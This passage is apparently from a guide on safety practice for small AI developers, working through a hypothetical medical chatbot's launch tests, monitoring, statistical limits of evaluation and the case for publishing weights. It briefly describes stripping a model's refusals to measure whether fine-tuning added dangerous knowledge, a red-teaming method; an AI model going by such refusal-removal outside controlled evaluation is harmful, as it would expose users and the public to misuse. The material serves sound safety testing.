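Before the hosted launch, the team lists four main harms. The chatbot might tell someone with chest pain to wait, recommend a dangerous dose, respond badly to a suicidal user, or expose private conversations. It might also help a poisoner, but anyone can already download the original model, so the firm only needs to check whether its own training has increased that risk.

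The firm can check the data it adds, though it can't filter the data used to train the original model. It decides against identity checks because most of the listed harms would happen to honest users, and identity documents would add to the private data it has to protect.

The firm puts the cheap measures in place in two weeks. The chatbot stops recommending doses and shows the official leaflet instead. The software adds advice on when to call an ambulance to every answer about symptoms, so this doesn't depend on the model recognising an emergency. The firm installs a free filter and tests it on 200 questions. Half are harmless questions about drugs, sex and suicide prevention, included to see how many the filter wrongly blocks. The firm also gives the model the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning to see whether its refusals have weakened.

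The staff can do all of this, but they can't reliably judge medical urgency, so the firm hires clinicians, some of them Spanish speakers. The clinicians write 300 descriptions of emergencies, half in each language, and judge the whole system's answers. Writing the descriptions takes 15 hours, and judging the answers takes 25, at five minutes each. They spend another 40 hours testing the system freely, mainly on medicines and mental health.

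The firm decides beforehand that a single missed emergency will delay the launch. If the chatbot misses 1% of emergencies, the test has a 95% chance of exposing at least one miss. But a much better chatbot that misses only 0.1% of emergencies would still fail the test 26% of the time.

Suppose the chatbot misses four emergencies, all in Spanish. The firm delays the launch, adds Spanish examples to the training data and pays for a second test. That test needs new questions, because a model trained on the old ones could pass without improving on others. The chatbot misses no emergencies in the second test.

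The 3/n rule means the true miss rate could still be as high as 1% overall, or 2% in Spanish. If the service later has 1,000 conversations a day and 1% concern emergencies, a 1% miss rate would mean one missed emergency every ten days. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean answers and $37,500 of judging time, three-quarters of the budget. This is why the automatic ambulance advice matters, although some users will ignore it.

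**The first month.** The firm starts with 100 conversations a day. With users' consent, staff can read all 2,800 from the first four weeks in about 93 hours, at two minutes each. A large provider couldn't have people read everything. Staff have a 94% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, but they must recognise it to catch it. Only about 28 of the conversations would concern emergencies, so the first month can't replace the clinicians' test. One named employee can switch off symptom questions at any hour without asking the managers.

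Publishing the weights would let hospitals run the model without sending patients' data elsewhere. It would also remove the filter, the ambulance advice, the conversation logs and the off switch. A clinic that downloads the model might assume the firm's test results apply to the model alone, although the clinicians tested the whole service.

The firm therefore pays for a test of the bare model on 300 new emergencies. Suppose the model misses six, which is compatible with a true miss rate between about 0.7% and 4.3%. Under its rule, the firm can't publish yet. It has enough money left to retrain the model and test it once more, and decides to keep the weights private if the model fails again. Without this limit, the firm could keep testing until the model passed by luck. A model that missed 1% of emergencies would have a 5% chance of passing any one test, but a 22% chance of passing at least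 one of five.

To test for deliberate misuse, the firm removes the refusals from both its own model and the original, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It then asks a toxicologist to judge both models' answers to 100 dangerous questions. It has decided to stop if its own model gives useful answers to at least ten more questions than the original. If the two models' results differ on 20 questions, a gap of ten or more in either direction would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. If the firm's model does better on 11 of these and the original on nine, there is no sign that the fine-tuning added dangerous knowledge, although a test this small could miss a modest increase.

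If the retrained model passes, the firm can publish it with the filter settings and a plain statement of what the clinicians tested. Downloaders may ignore both. If the firm won't accept that, it can keep hosting the model and offer hospitals a contract that limits what the firm stores.

### Whether small developers matter

One objection to all this work is that small developers add little risk. They rarely train the most capable models, and many build on models that criminals can already use. Their products also reach fewer people than the leading AI systems, which Bengio and colleagues estimate have at least 700 million weekly users. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

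The objection is mostly right at present for weapons and large cyberattacks. A firm that builds a booking chatbot on an API would waste money testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. But the legislature also found that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, which may require further laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 calculations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of their developers may have revenue below $500 million and so have only the lighter duties.

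A small staff doesn't guarantee a small audience. One person can publish weights that thousands of others download and build into products. Small products also add up. If 10,000 firms each had 1,000 conversations a day, the daily total would be ten million.

The objection is weakest for harms that come from a product's particular use. A health chatbot adds no risk if it repeats a mistake its users would have read elsewhere, but it adds risk if they would otherwise have called a nurse. The existence of larger and more dangerous models makes no difference to those users. Heavy duties could also backfire by driving the firm out of business and leaving its users with a general chatbot that no clinician had tested in Spanish.

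A small developer can account for the objection by spending in proportion to the harm its own product could add. In the example, the firm budgets $24,000 for clinicians' tests and $8,000 to check for dangerous knowledge. If it never published the weights, it could skip the dangerous-knowledge check and the clinicians' test of the bare model, saving $14,000.
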